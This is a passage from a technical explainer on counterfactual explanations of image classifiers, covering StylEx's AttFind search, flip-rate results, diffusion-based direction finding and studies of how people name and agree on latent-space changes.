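
$$\mathcal{L}_{cls} = D_{KL}\big[C(x') \,\|\, C(x)\big]$$

If the classifier gives a leaf a 90% probability of being sick but gives the copy only 50%, the loss is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.1)$, or about 0.51. It would be zero if the probabilities matched. A small brown spot covers so few pixels that leaving it out barely affects the pixel loss, and the copy still looks like a realistic healthy leaf. But if the spot is what made the classifier's output "sick", leaving it out makes this last term large.

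### The AttFind search

After training, a search called AttFind looks for the StyleSpace coordinates that push images towards a chosen class $y$. It begins with a set $X$ of images that the classifier puts in some other class, a maximum number $M$ of coordinates to find, and a threshold $t$. It then runs as follows:

1. Start an empty list $S_y$ of chosen coordinates and an empty list $D_y$ of their directions.
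2. For each image $x$ in $X$ and each coordinate $s$ not yet chosen, raise the coordinate, redraw the image, and record the change in the classifier's score for $y$ as $\Delta[x, s, +1]$. Lower it instead and record $\Delta[x, s, -1]$.
3. For each coordinate and direction, average these changes over all the images in $X$.
4. If a coordinate has a positive average in both directions, set both averages to zero.
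5. Add the coordinate with the largest average to $S_y$, and its direction to $D_y$.
6. Remove from $X$ every image whose score rose by more than $t$ under that change. These images count as explained.
7. Go back to step 2, unless $M$ coordinates have been found or no images remain.

The text of *Explaining in Style* makes clear that either limit should end the search, but its pseudocode joins the two conditions for continuing with "or", which would keep the loop running until both limits were reached. The scores are logits, the raw numbers that a network converts into probabilities at the end. Probabilities would hide some effects. With two classes, raising the logit by 2 takes a probability from 50% to 88%, but from 1% to only 7%.

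Here is an invented case with four leaves, A to D, that a classifier labels healthy. The search looks for changes that make them "sick", with $M = 3$ and a threshold of 1. The numbers are changes in the logit for "sick" when each of three coordinates goes up or down:

| Leaf | 1 up | 1 down | 2 up | 2 down | 3 up | 3 down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | −2.0 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 4.0 | −0.8 |
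| B | 2.6 | −1.8 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| C | 0.2 | −0.1 | −1.5 | 1.4 | 3.8 | −0.6 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.1 | −2.0 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Average | 1.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

Coordinate 3 has the largest average, 1.7, when it goes up. Its average is also positive when it goes down, because raising it makes A and C look sicker to the classifier and lowering it does the same for B and D. Step 4 therefore sets both averages to zero. The largest remaining average is 1.5, so the search picks coordinate 1 with the direction "up". Raising coordinate 1 increases the scores of A and B by more than 1, and the search removes those two leaves.

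Only C and D are left for the next round. Lowering coordinate 2 now has an average effect of 1.5, up from 0.8 when A and B were included. Coordinate 3 again has positive averages in both directions, 1.7 and 0.8, and again drops out. The search picks coordinate 2 with the direction "down", which explains both leaves, and it stops because no images remain. It returns two coordinates although $M$ allowed three.

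Removing explained images keeps the search from repeatedly finding the same change. Suppose a fourth coordinate had darkened the same patches as coordinate 1, with an average effect of 1.3 that came almost entirely from A and B. It would have ranked above coordinate 2 on the full set, but would have almost no effect on the images that remain after A and B are removed.

However, the consistency check can reject a coordinate that strongly affects the classifier. Raising coordinate 3 had the strongest effect of any change on leaf A, but the coordinate never reaches the list because it pushes some images' scores up and others down. Averaging over β loses such properties too. Leaving out coordinate 3 may help people who have to name the changes, since no simple sentence such as "browner leaves score as sicker" would be true of it. In the printed pseudocode, the check starts afresh each round,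 so a rejected coordinate could return once the images that disagreed were gone.

AttFind also needs a lot of computing, because testing 9,088 StyleSpace values in two directions on 100 images requires generating about 1.8 million images. The effect on a given image is the same in every round, so a program can store the results instead of recomputing them. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022), which explains classifiers of chest X-rays, reduces the number of tests with a search called EigenFind. It moves images along the top $k$ eigenvectors of StyleSpace, each of which combines many coordinates, so the work grows with $k$ instead of with the number of coordinates. The resulting changes could be harder to name, because an eigenvector can combine channels that each control one local property.

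The list from AttFind describes a classifier's behaviour over many images. To explain one image, StylEx can test each listed coordinate on it and show those with the largest effects. For one face in an age classifier, the five strongest changes differed from those with the largest average effects across the dataset. StylEx can also combine changes, adding the coordinate that helps most at each step until the prediction flips. On one diseased leaf, three changes that each had a small effect together changed the classifier's output to "healthy".

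### How many predictions flip?

To test whether the coordinates it found were sufficient, *Explaining in Style* measured the flip rate, the share of images whose predicted class flipped after changes to at most ten of the top coordinates, on 1,000 random images for each classifier. It compared StylEx with two alternatives that use an ordinary StyleGAN2, trained without the classifier. One selects coordinates with AttFind. The other uses the method of Wu and colleagues, who introduced StyleSpace, and picks the coordinates whose values differ most between images with different labels.

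| Classifier | StylEx | Ordinary generator, AttFind | Ordinary generator, coordinates chosen by label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Age of a face | 93.9% | 93.0% | 16.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 14.6% |
| Gender of a face | 83.2% | 82.7% | 14.3% |
| Wild cat species | 66.7% | 18.9% | 11.8% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 1.0% |

For faces, nearly all the improvement comes from AttFind, the search for coordinates that affect the classifier, because an ordinary generator already renders glasses, wrinkles and hair well. Choosing coordinates that differ between labelled groups of images works much worse, because a coordinate can differ between the groups without affecting the classifier.

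Training the generator with the classifier matters most for retinas. The classifier looks for diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, and its signs are small. When the generator was trained without the classifier, all its retinal images were classified as "healthy". No coordinate could add or remove the disease, so both selection methods scored zero. With conditioning and the classifier loss, the generator drew the signs, and the classification flipped for every image. The test adds or removes both together, so the table can't be used to work out how much each contributes. Leaves and wild cats fall between these extremes.

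Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that ten changes are rarely enough to flip the classifier's decision. With 40 coordinates, the flip rate rises to 94%, but the annotator then has 40 changes to name, each with only a modest effect.

These figures measure whether a set of changes is enough to flip a prediction. They don't directly measure how often the original prediction depended on the property in question. Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, score the two separately. For an attribute $A$ that is either present ($a$) or absent ($\hat{a}$), and a prediction that is either positive ($y$) or negative ($\hat{y}$), the scores are

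$$\text{SUF} = P(y_{A \leftarrow a} \mid \hat{a}, \hat{y}), \qquad \text{NEC} = P(\hat{y}_{A \leftarrow \hat{a}} \mid a, y)$$

Sufficiency is the chance that adding the attribute turns a negative prediction positive, and necessity is the chance that removing it turns a positive prediction negative. For example, adding glasses might make a classifier label almost any face "old", while removing them from old people might change very few predictions because grey hair and wrinkles remain. Alipour and colleagues learn directions for attributes that already have labels, partly because they find that directions discovered without labels can mix several attributes and can be hard to label.

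Other groups had trouble repeating the StylEx experiments. In *[Re] Explaining in Style* (2022), van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues attribute this to the computing time and to gaps in the published description, and they built a smaller version that needs fewer resources. Another team, in a paper also titled *[Re] Explaining in Style*, found that the training code was missing, so they reimplemented the method and trained new models on three datasets. The flip rates are therefore best read as results for these particular generators and classifiers.

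### Ranking coordinates by slope

AttFind learns what a coordinate does by changing it and looking. Calculus offers a cheaper way. Since the generator and the classifier are both neural networks, a program can compute how steeply the classifier's score rises or falls with each coordinate, and it gets the slopes for all the coordinates in one backward pass through the two networks. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, rank the StyleSpace coordinates this way. For images with the true class $i$, the score of coordinate $j$ is the average slope

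$$g_j = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\frac{\partial\, C_i(G(s))}{\partial s_j}\right]$$

They wanted to know what makes a classifier fail, so they looked for coordinates that lower the score of the correct class. Their images were MNIST digits, half clean and half with added blur and noise. They trained both the StyleGAN2 generator and the classifier, which had 97% accuracy, on this mixture. They then took a digit and moved each of the ten top-ranked coordinates until the score for the correct class fell to 0.5.

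Le Coz and colleagues looked at the results and judged that three of the ten coordinates added noise, three distorted the shape of the digit, three hid part of it, and one made it fainter. The effects also depended on the digit. For a 4, the failures came from noise or a distorted shape, while a 3 tended to turn into an 8, a 1 or a 5. When a 3 has turned into another digit, the classifier is arguably right to change its answer, so the change is little evidence of a weakness in the classifier.

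A slope describes the effect of only a very small step. When choosing examples for each digit, Le Coz and colleagues skipped some highly ranked coordinates because moving them had no effect on the classification. A slope also doesn't reflect how far a coordinate normally varies. A coordinate with a slope of 2 that typically varies by 0.1 changes the score by about 0.2, while one with a slope of 0.5 that typically varies by 3 changes it by about 1.5 but ranks lower. AttFind avoids the first problem because it measures the effect of a full step. The AttFind search also needs only the classifier's outputs, whereas the slope method needs access to its internal weights, although StylEx's training also has to send gradients through the classifier.

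One could combine the two rankings by using slopes to reduce thousands of coordinates to a few hundred, then testing those with actual changes. This would miss any coordinate that has no effect near the starting image but a large effect further out.

### Selecting directions in diffusion models

*DiffEx* (Bourou, Mahanta and colleagues, 2025) applies most of the StylEx method to a diffusion autoencoder, whose encoder supplies a list of latent values to search. It appends the classifier's score to this list and uses the same Kullback–Leibler loss as StylEx. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) introduces a different system, also called DiffEx, that starts from words instead.

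Bourou and colleagues then train small networks to propose directions. Training rewards each network for making similar changes to different images, and for making changes unlike those of the other networks. The step a network proposes depends on the image, so these directions, unlike those from GANSpace, are not fixed combinations of coordinates. Finally, a search much like AttFind shifts a sample of images along each direction, keeps a direction if it changes the classifier's output enough on average, and removes the images that direction explains. On faces, Bourou and colleagues trained ten directions, and only some of them changed the output of a gender classifier. One of these shortened the hair, and another added makeup.

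Bourou and colleagues designed the method for microscopy, where people often can't see what separates two groups of cells. In one dataset, a classifier distinguished untreated breast cancer cells from cells treated with the drug Latrunculin B. One direction removed the cytoplasm (the material around the nucleus) and nearly all the cells. Another removed most of the cytoplasm but kept several nuclei, and a third pulled the nuclei together and weakened the red colour channel. In a second dataset, the drug used scatters a structure called the Golgi apparatus, and all the directions showed this scattering. An annotator would have given them all the same name, even though training had pushed them to differ. Bourou and colleagues suggest that the dataset's two colour channels may have left little else to vary.

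One direction per class may also be too few. A leaf can look sick because it has spots or because it has turned yellow, and the direction from "healthy" to "sick" is different in each case. *DifCluE* (2025) therefore clusters the latent vectors of a diffusion autoencoder within each class, then uses a linear classifier to find a separate direction for each cluster.

Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, avoid searching by trial and error. They take the list $z$ that a finished network such as CLIP computes from an image, and split it into components, each with its own direction $v_k$. They approximate the classifier with a linear function $w^{\top}z$, whose sign gives the predicted class. The shift along $v_k$ that exactly reverses this score has a simple formula:

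$$\delta = \frac{-2\, w^{\top} z}{w^{\top} v_k}\, v_k$$

Adding $\delta$ to $z$ changes the score from $w^{\top}z$ to $-w^{\top}z$. A diffusion model then draws the image for the new list. The denominator, $w^{\top}v_k$, measures how relevant a component is. If $w^{\top}z$ is 1 and $w^{\top}v_k$ is 0.5, the step is 4 units long. If $w^{\top}v_k$ is only 0.01, the step is 200 units long, which probably takes the list far outside anything the diffusion model has learned to draw. So almost any component can flip the prediction in theory, but only some produce a believable image when they do.

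The method produced about 12 face images per second on one graphics processor, while an earlier method, SCE, needed about 50 seconds per image. When Bender and Morik derived the components without labels from simple pictures of a square on a background, one component controlled the square's brightness and another the background's. The remaining two mixed the square's horizontal and vertical position. They point out that diagonal axes describe a position just as correctly as horizontal and vertical ones, which is another example of the rotation problem.

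### Flips without a visible change

All these searches reward a change in the classifier's output, and an image can produce one without looking any different. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, explain the danger with a standard attack on classifiers:

$$x_{adv} = x + \eta \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{pred}\big)$$

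An adversarial attack changes every pixel by a tiny amount $\eta$, in whichever direction makes the wrong answer more likely. The resulting adversarial example has a new prediction and is very close to the original, as a good counterfactual image should be, but the change contains nothing a person could name. Oueslati and colleagues try to prevent this by building concepts that people have defined in advance into the diffusion model and editing images through those concepts.

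Generators make such results less likely, because they mostly draw things that occur in their training images. The classifier loss in StylEx weakens this protection somewhat, because it rewards the generator for producing the right classifier output, whether through a real brown spot or a faint pattern that happens to trigger the classifier. On faces, a generator trained without the classifier had a flip rate almost as high as StylEx's, so hidden patterns learned from the classifier can't explain much of the result. On retinas, that generator flipped nothing, so the comparison doesn't rule out such patterns. The better evidence there is that the top changes matched known signs of the disease.

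Bourou and colleagues argue that their images contain no such patterns, citing the classifier's accuracy on the reconstructions, which was 99.5% for faces and 95% for the Golgi cells. This test is weak because their training rewarded reconstructions for receiving the same score as the original, so a hidden pattern that produced that score would also have raised the accuracy.

Bender and Morik use a stricter measure, the non-adversarial flip rate. They train a second classifier from scratch to imitate the first, and count a flip only if both classifiers' predictions change. An attack that exploits the exact weights of one network will often fail on the other. For a classifier of blond hair, their method reached 42.0%, compared with 12.0% to 26.5% for three methods that follow the classifier's gradient. SCE, the slow method, reached 92.0%. The second classifier reproduces the first's behavior,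 including its biases, which is useful when the aim is to expose them. But agreement between the two networks doesn't show that a person would see the change. *Explaining in Style* didn't report this measure, though it did ask people to tell its coordinates apart.

### What the search hands over

In the leaf example, the search returned "coordinate 1, up" and "coordinate 2, down". This shows which coordinates change the classifier's output, in which direction, and by how much on average, but not whether coordinate 1 makes spots or yellow edges. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their method and suggest that better ways of communicating what each coordinate controls would improve their explanations.

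A coordinate that sways the classifier may still be hard to name, because none of the searches checks whether it changes a single visible thing. AttFind's consistency check concerns only the direction in which the score moves. A coordinate that added glasses to some faces and wrinkles to others could pass it, as long as both changes made the classifier's output "older".

Researchers can sometimes check a proposed description without the generator. After seeing the Golgi apparatus scatter in their edited images, Bourou and colleagues used cell-measuring software on the real photographs and confirmed that its area differed between treated and untreated cells. They already knew what the drug does, so they knew what to measure. In newer medical uses, there may be no known effect to look for. Oran Lang, lead author of *Explaining in Style*, and colleagues later applied StylEx to photographs of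 eyes and to chest X-rays. According to *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, the system automatically found and displayed the top visual attributes, but people then had to form hypotheses about them. The review calls for experts from several disciplines to interpret the results.

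## How are people asked to name a change, and do they agree?

Researchers have several ways of turning a result such as "coordinate 1, up" into words. Some have labelled directions themselves. Others have asked viewers only to recognise a change, asked them for a short phrase, or paid crowd workers to describe whatever they noticed. These procedures don't all measure the same thing. People told to name one change will probably agree more often than people told to describe everything they notice in the same pictures.

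### Labels from the researchers

In GANSpace, Härkönen and colleagues explored generators with sliders and gave directions names such as "baldness", "makeup" and "white hair". This takes little time, and the people naming the directions know the generator well and can try each one on as many base images as they like. But readers see only the directions the researchers chose to show. *CLIP2StyleGAN* (2021), which introduces an automatic way to label directions, notes that GANSpace's labels are manual and its directions all hand-picked. Schwettmann and colleagues add that GANSpace labels only a handful of its directions, so what most of them change remains unknown.

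Readers also can't tell from one person's label whether others would choose the same word, or what the word leaves out. Härkönen and colleagues called one direction "gender", and at its most "male" end the person in the picture also seemed to be standing at a microphone. They mention this side effect in their paper, but someone who knew only the label wouldn't expect it.

### Recognising a change without naming it

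In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, Voynov and Babenko (2020) had eleven people with a background in machine learning or computer vision judge directions. Each assessor saw a direction applied to ten random base images and said whether it worked consistently across them and whether it affected a single, easily interpreted factor. Two yeses gave the direction a mark of 1, and any other answers gave it 0. The score for a set of directions was the average mark.

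Voynov and Babenko compared individual latent coordinates with directions they had trained to be easy to tell apart. The trained directions scored 0.47 on handwritten digits, compared with 0.00 for the coordinates. The scores were 0.26 and 0.00 on anime faces, 0.30 and 0.22 on celebrity faces, and 0.69 and 0.66 on BigGAN, a generator trained on a thousand classes of photographs. Assessors can screen hundreds of directions quickly with yes-or-no questions, but two of them can both answer yes while thinking of different names.

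*Explaining in Style* tested recognition more directly, using workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first part of its user study, a viewer saw two animations on the left, both made by changing the same coordinate, and two on the right, labelled A and B. One of these was made with the same coordinate as the left pair and the other with a different one. The viewer had to say whether A or B showed the same transformation as the left pair, so someone guessing would be right half the time. The study compared the top six coordinates that StylEx found for each classifier with a baseline of six coordinates from an ordinary StyleGAN2, chosen by Wu and colleagues' method of comparing labelled groups of images.

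| Classifier | StylEx | Baseline | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of a face | 0.983 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Gender of a face | 0.96 | 0.783 | 0.5 |
| Cats or dogs | 0.933 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 0.916 | 0.91 | 0.5 |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the raw accuracies understate the gap between the two methods for cats and dogs. If a share $p$ of viewers see the resemblance and the rest guess, accuracy is $p + (1-p)/2$, so $p$ is twice the accuracy minus 1. This gives 0.30 for the baseline and 0.87 for StylEx. Viewers did equally well with both methods on leaves, but the baseline's leaf coordinates rarely flip the classifier's decision, so the baseline changes they recognised explain little about the classifier.

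A high score in this test shows that a coordinate does something similar to different images and that viewers can tell it from the other five, but not that it changes only one thing. If a coordinate added both glasses and wrinkles to every face, viewers would have two clues and might match the animations more easily. Viewers could also succeed without being able to name what they saw, which may well happen with leaves.

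### A phrase of one to four words

In the second part of the study, a different group of people saw animations of one coordinate and described "the single most prominent attribute" that changed, in one to four words. All but one of the StylEx coordinates had a word that appeared in every description, and only two coordinates shared their most common word. For the baseline, fewer than half the coordinates had a word that appeared in every description, and two pairs of coordinates each shared their most common word.

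The researchers ran the naming test only on the face classifiers and on cats and dogs. They chose these subjects because lay people know them and would be more likely to write similar words. The result therefore provides little evidence about leaves or retinas. The supplement names the coordinates for those classifiers, such as "Rotten Apex" for a leaf and "Cotton Wool" for a retina, but the researchers didn't test whether viewers would come up with these names.

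The supplement to *Explaining in Style* gives no total number of participants. Its sample questions have ten answers each in the matching test and five or six in the naming test. It also prints some of the descriptions, and agreement looks weaker in them than in the summary. For one face coordinate, all six people mentioned glasses, but two said they got bigger, one said smaller, one said narrower, and two gave no direction. For another, all six mentioned eyebrows, but they disagreed on whether they got thicker, thinner or darker. The looping animations may be partly responsible, since they make it hard to tell which picture came first.

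All five people also agreed that one coordinate changed the ears, which they described as lengthening, growing, puffing up, moving and pricking. The supplement calls what seems to be the same coordinate "Ear is Dropped/Pointed". For a coordinate that affected a cat's eyes, three people wrote "pupil" and two wrote "eye", and the researchers counted these as one word, "Eye/Pupil", shared by all five. This is reasonable because the pupil is part of the eye, but it means that somebody has to judge which words count as the same.

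In most of these cases, everyone agreed on which part of the face changed, which a heat map could have shown, but they often gave different descriptions of how it changed.

Unanimity is also easier to reach in a small group. If each person has a 90% chance of using a certain word, all six members of a group will use it 53% of the time, but all thirty members of a larger group will do so only 4% of the time. Van de Geijn and colleagues, one of the two teams that tried to replicate StylEx, repeated both parts of the study with 30 people in each. Their matching results were close to the originals, at 0.94 for gender and 0.978 for age. In the naming test, no word appeared in everyone's description:

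| Subject | Most common word and the share of people who used it |
|---|---|
| Faces | mustache 0.93, eyebrow 0.90, glass 0.90, eye 0.77, mouth 0.70, bright 0.37, tooth 0.30 |
| Cats and dogs | ear 0.90, eye 0.73, mouth 0.73 |

They conclude that most people used the same word for every coordinate except the one that changed skin colour. But their figures show a second exception: only 30% wrote "tooth" for the coordinate that affected the teeth. For skin, the answers split between "bright", "skin" and "light", which may well describe the same change. Still, for eight of the ten coordinates, at least 70% of participants used the same word, so the original finding holds in a weaker form. The other replication, *[Re] Explaining in Style*, had 54 participants and lower-quality images, and found the coordinates identifiable "to a certain degree".

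The printed instructions gave people no way to say that nothing changed or that too much changed. Later studies of concepts in image models have added such an option. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people named sets of images in one or two words or wrote "no pattern". In *CFM* (2026), crowd workers judged names for a vision model's concepts and could choose "NA" if no name fit. Without such an option, people who see no clear change still have to write something, and some will name the most obvious part of the picture.

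### Free descriptions of scenes

Schwettmann and colleagues wanted names for changes in whole scenes, where a phrase of four words would leave out too much. Their generator was a version of BigGAN trained on photographs of 365 kinds of place. Random directions tended to change many things at once, at every scale, so they first searched for what they call layer-selective directions. Let $G_\ell(z)$ be the output of the generator's first $\ell$ layers for a starting list $z$. They looked for a direction $d$ of length 1 that disturbs this output as little as possible:

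$$d_\ell = \arg\min_{\|d\|=1} \; \|G_\ell(z+d) - G_\ell(z)\|^2$$

Early layers determine the layout of a scene, and later layers determine its finer details. A direction that barely changes one layer therefore preserves much of what that layer controls. The search began at the last layer and moved towards the first, and each new direction had to be perpendicular to those already found for later layers. This kept the search from returning the same change repeatedly.

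They found 20 directions for each of 64 random starting lists, or 1,280 in total. They applied each direction in four kinds of scene: cottages, kitchens, lakes and medinas (outdoor markets). This produced 5,120 pairs of images, and for each pair a crowd worker wrote one or two sentences about how the first image had changed into the second. One worker wrote that snow had appeared, the sky had turned electric blue with eerie dark clouds, and the scene looked colder.

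A program then corrected the spelling, reduced words to their basic forms and dropped general terms such as "image". Phrases like "less green" counted as a decrease in "green". The description of the snowy cottage became eight words: snow, sky, electric, blue, eerie, dark, cloud and cold. The whole set contained 2,800 distinct terms, of which 1,372 appeared more than once and 122 appeared in all four kinds of scene. Among terms used more than 20 times, 48% were attributes such as "warmer", 32% were objects, and 20% were geometric terms such as "angle".

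Each image pair had only one description, so this collection can't show whether two people would describe the same change alike. To find out, Schwettmann and colleagues collected ten descriptions for each of 1,800 directions: 600 of their own, 600 found with GANSpace's method, and 600 random ones. They then used two measures from machine translation research to score how similar the descriptions of each change were.

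BLEU counts the runs of words that two sentences have in common. If $p_n$ is the share of one sentence's runs of $n$ words that also occur in the other, then

$$\text{BLEU} = b \,(p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $b$ is a penalty for sentences that are too short. Take "more people in the street" and "fewer people in the street". They share four words out of five, three pairs out of four, two triples out of three and one run of four out of two. The product is 0.2 and its fourth root is 0.67, or 67 on the usual scale from 0 to 100, although the sentences describe opposite changes. "It is darker" and "night has fallen" would score zero.

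BERTScore compares meanings instead. A language model converts every word into a list of numbers that depends on its context, and the score is based on how closely each word matches its nearest counterpart in the other sentence. The version used here averages over the words $x_i$ of one sentence:

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_j \; \cos(x_i, y_j)$$

where $m$ is the number of words in that sentence and the $y_j$ are the words of the other. "Darker" and "night" can now count as a partial match.

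| Directions | Distinct words used | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,316 | 8.86 | 0.375 |
| GANSpace | 2,975 | 8.24 | 0.343 |
| Layer-selective | 3,156 | 7.17 | 0.393 |

Descriptions of the layer-selective directions shared the fewest words but were the closest in meaning. Schwettmann and colleagues infer that their annotators noticed the same changes and phrased them differently. If so, counting exact words underestimates how well people agree when they write freely, and "eye" and "pupil" would be a small example. The evidence is fairly thin, however, because the lead over random directions in similarity of meaning is 0.018 and the published comparison gives no margin of error.

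More surprisingly, random directions scored higher than GANSpace's on both measures, even though they tend to change many features at once. Perhaps a large, messy change includes one feature so conspicuous that everyone mentions it. Whatever the reason, people's descriptions can agree even when a direction changes several features.

### One direction for each word

An eight-word description doesn't show which part of the direction produces the snow and which produces the dark sky. Schwettmann and colleagues use a regression to separate these parts. They assume that directions add up like the words that describe them, so the direction for "tall red building" is roughly the sum of the directions for "tall", "red" and "building". They acknowledge that this is a simplification, because "red" means something different for hair than for brick.

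Let $W$ be a table with a row for each description and a column for each word, containing 1 where the description uses the word and 0 elsewhere. Let $D$ hold the corresponding latent directions, one per row. The unknown table $E$ has one row per word, and each row is the direction for that word. The regression picks the $E$ that minimises $\|WE - D\|^2 + \lambda\|E\|^2$, where $\lambda$ sets a penalty on long directions. The solution is

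$$E = (W^\top W + \lambda I)^{-1} W^\top D$$

Here is a small invented case. The latent space has two coordinates, the first of which adds snow while the second makes the scene darker. Annotators describe three directions: (1, 0) as "snow", (0, 1) as "dark", and (1, 1) as "snow, dark". With $\lambda = 1$, the pieces of the formula are

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \quad W^\top W + \lambda I = \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}, \quad W^\top D = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

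and the result is

$$E = \frac{1}{8}\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\-1&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.625&0.125\\0.125&0.625\end{pmatrix}$$

The first row, the direction for "snow", contains a fifth as much darkening as snow. Averaging the two directions whose descriptions mention snow would have given (1, 0.5), with half as much darkening as snow. The regression does better because it uses the second description to estimate how much of the third direction belongs to "dark". With no penalty ($\lambda = 0$), it would have recovered exactly (1, 0) and (0, 1), but an unpenalized regression can produce extreme results when there are thousands of words and the descriptions are noisy.

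The method depends on people mentioning every change they see. Suppose the third annotator had written only "snow", although the scene also got darker. Then the same formula gives (0.67, 0.33) for "snow", and the share of darkening is back to a half. The regression cannot detect the missing word. It also cannot separate words that always occur together, so if "snow" and "cold" always did, both would get the same direction.

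A large $\lambda$ weakens the separation further, and Schwettmann and colleagues used $\lambda = 100$. When a second word often accompanies the first, the regression removes roughly $n/(n+\lambda)$ of the second word's influence on the first word's direction, where $n$ is the number of descriptions that contain the second word. That is about half for a word that occurs 100 times and about a sixth for one that occurs 20 times. Only 152 of the 2,800 terms appeared more than 20 times, so the directions for many words probably still reflect the less common words that appear with them.

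### Do the words work for other people?

Schwettmann and colleagues tested the resulting vocabulary by reversing the task. They gave people a word, a new starting image and four altered versions of that image. One version used the direction for that word, and the other three used directions for other words. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25. Five people answered for each of three starting images, giving 15 answers per word.

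| Test | Kitchen | Lake | Medina | Cottage | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New starting image, same kind of scene | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Different kind of scene | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Two words combined | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.44 |

The first row is good evidence that the words mean something to people who didn't write them. Among the 20 most frequent words for each scene, attributes averaged 0.79, objects 0.64 and geometry 0.47. In kitchens, everyone picked the right picture for "blue", while "wall", "table" and "angle" each scored 0.13, worse than guessing. Nearly all the attributes in that list concern colour or light, so they may be easy to recognise partly because they affect the whole picture.

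Results for single words are much less certain than the averages. The paper reports that people recognised 94% of the words more often than chance. A word passes that test with four correct answers out of 15, and someone guessing would get four or more right about 54% of the time. The 94% is therefore well above the share of words that would pass through guessing, but a word that only just passes could easily be one that nobody recognises.

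Directions worked less well when moved to another kind of scene. The paper describes people as recognizing these changes a majority of the time, but the average of 0.39 is above chance and below half. Some failures are expected, since there is little at a lake for an "appliances" direction to change. Other directions worked surprisingly well, such as one that added snow to a medina even though the generator had seen no snowy medinas in training. To test combinations, Schwettmann and colleagues averaged two directions. Two of the three wrong pictures each contained one of the right words, and people who chose wrongly tended to pick one of those two.

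This test goes further than counting shared words because it checks whether people can use the word to pick the right picture. However, the wrong answers limit what it can detect. If the direction for "snow" also darkens the scene, people will still choose the snowy picture over ones with more trees or a redder roof, so the test will miss the darkening.

### Agreement beyond chance

Agreement can also come cheaply. People who describe changes to a face will often write "face", whatever has changed. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, discuss a standard correction for this called Krippendorff's alpha:

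$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average distance between descriptions of the same change, and $D_e$ is the average distance between descriptions of different changes. $D_e$ estimates the distance expected by chance, because descriptions of different changes can resemble each other only through people's general habits. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1, and a score of 0 means that descriptions of the same change are no more alike than descriptions of different ones.

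The distance can be anything that compares two descriptions. In the simplest case it is 0 for the same word and 1 for different words, and as *Sparse Probability of Agreement* (2022) shows, $D_o$ is then one minus the share of pairs that agree. Imagine two studies in which three people each name three face coordinates in one word:

| Coordinate | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | glasses, glasses, glasses | face, face, face |
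| 2 | teeth, teeth, teeth | face, face, face |
| 3 | eyebrows, eyebrows, eyes | face, face, nose |

In each study, two of the nine pairs of answers about the same coordinate differ, so $D_o = 2/9 = 0.22$. In the first study, all 27 pairs of answers about different coordinates differ, so $D_e = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.78$. In the second, only the six pairs of "nose" and "face" differ, so $D_e = 6/27 = 0.22$ and $\alpha = 0$. Yet both studies have the same number of coordinates with a word that everyone used, two out of three.

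*Explaining in Style* didn't report a corrected score, but it checked whether different coordinates had the same most common word, which would have revealed the flaw in the second study. *ConEx* (2026) makes a similar comparison numerically. It had 58 people describe highlighted image concepts in one or two words, then measured how similar the descriptions were, on average, for the same concept and for different concepts in the same class. A good set of concepts should have a high average for the first and a low average for the second.

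Correcting for chance doesn't help with the eyebrow example, where people agreed on the part but disagreed about the change. If the distance function reduces "thicker eyebrows" and "thinner eyebrows" to "eyebrows", their distance is 0 and they count as perfect agreement. A function that treats every difference in wording as full disagreement would make the opposite mistake, counting "eye" and "pupil" as completely different answers. Braylan and colleagues warn that a poor choice of distance function can hide real agreement, and that the acceptable level of alpha varies greatly with the task and the distance function. An alpha of 0.6 for short phrases about faces therefore can't be compared directly with 0.6 for sentences about kitchens.

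### What a shared name can leave out

When people who can't see each other's answers use similar words for one change and different words for others, that is good evidence that they all recognise something in the pictures. Braylan and colleagues caution against confusing agreement with correctness, because annotators can have the same bias, and a group of similar people may all miss the same problem. With latent coordinates, an obvious change can easily lead everyone to miss a subtler one. If a coordinate adds glasses and slightly lightens the skin, everyone may write "glasses", and alpha could be 1 even though nobody named the change in skin tone.

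Asking for "the single most prominent attribute" makes this more likely, because people who notice a second change cannot report it. *CLIP2StyleGAN* instead showed each of 342 pairs of original and edited faces to three crowd workers and asked each worker for three words describing how the edited face differed. The researchers grouped words with similar meanings and counted them. For a direction the system had labelled "youth, children", 45% of the words were grouped under "child" and 24% under "age", but another 25% under "mouth". The system had earlier split a direction that mixed youth with smiling into two, so the mouth change may be left over from the smile. If each worker had given only one word, most might have written "child", and the mouth change could have gone unreported.

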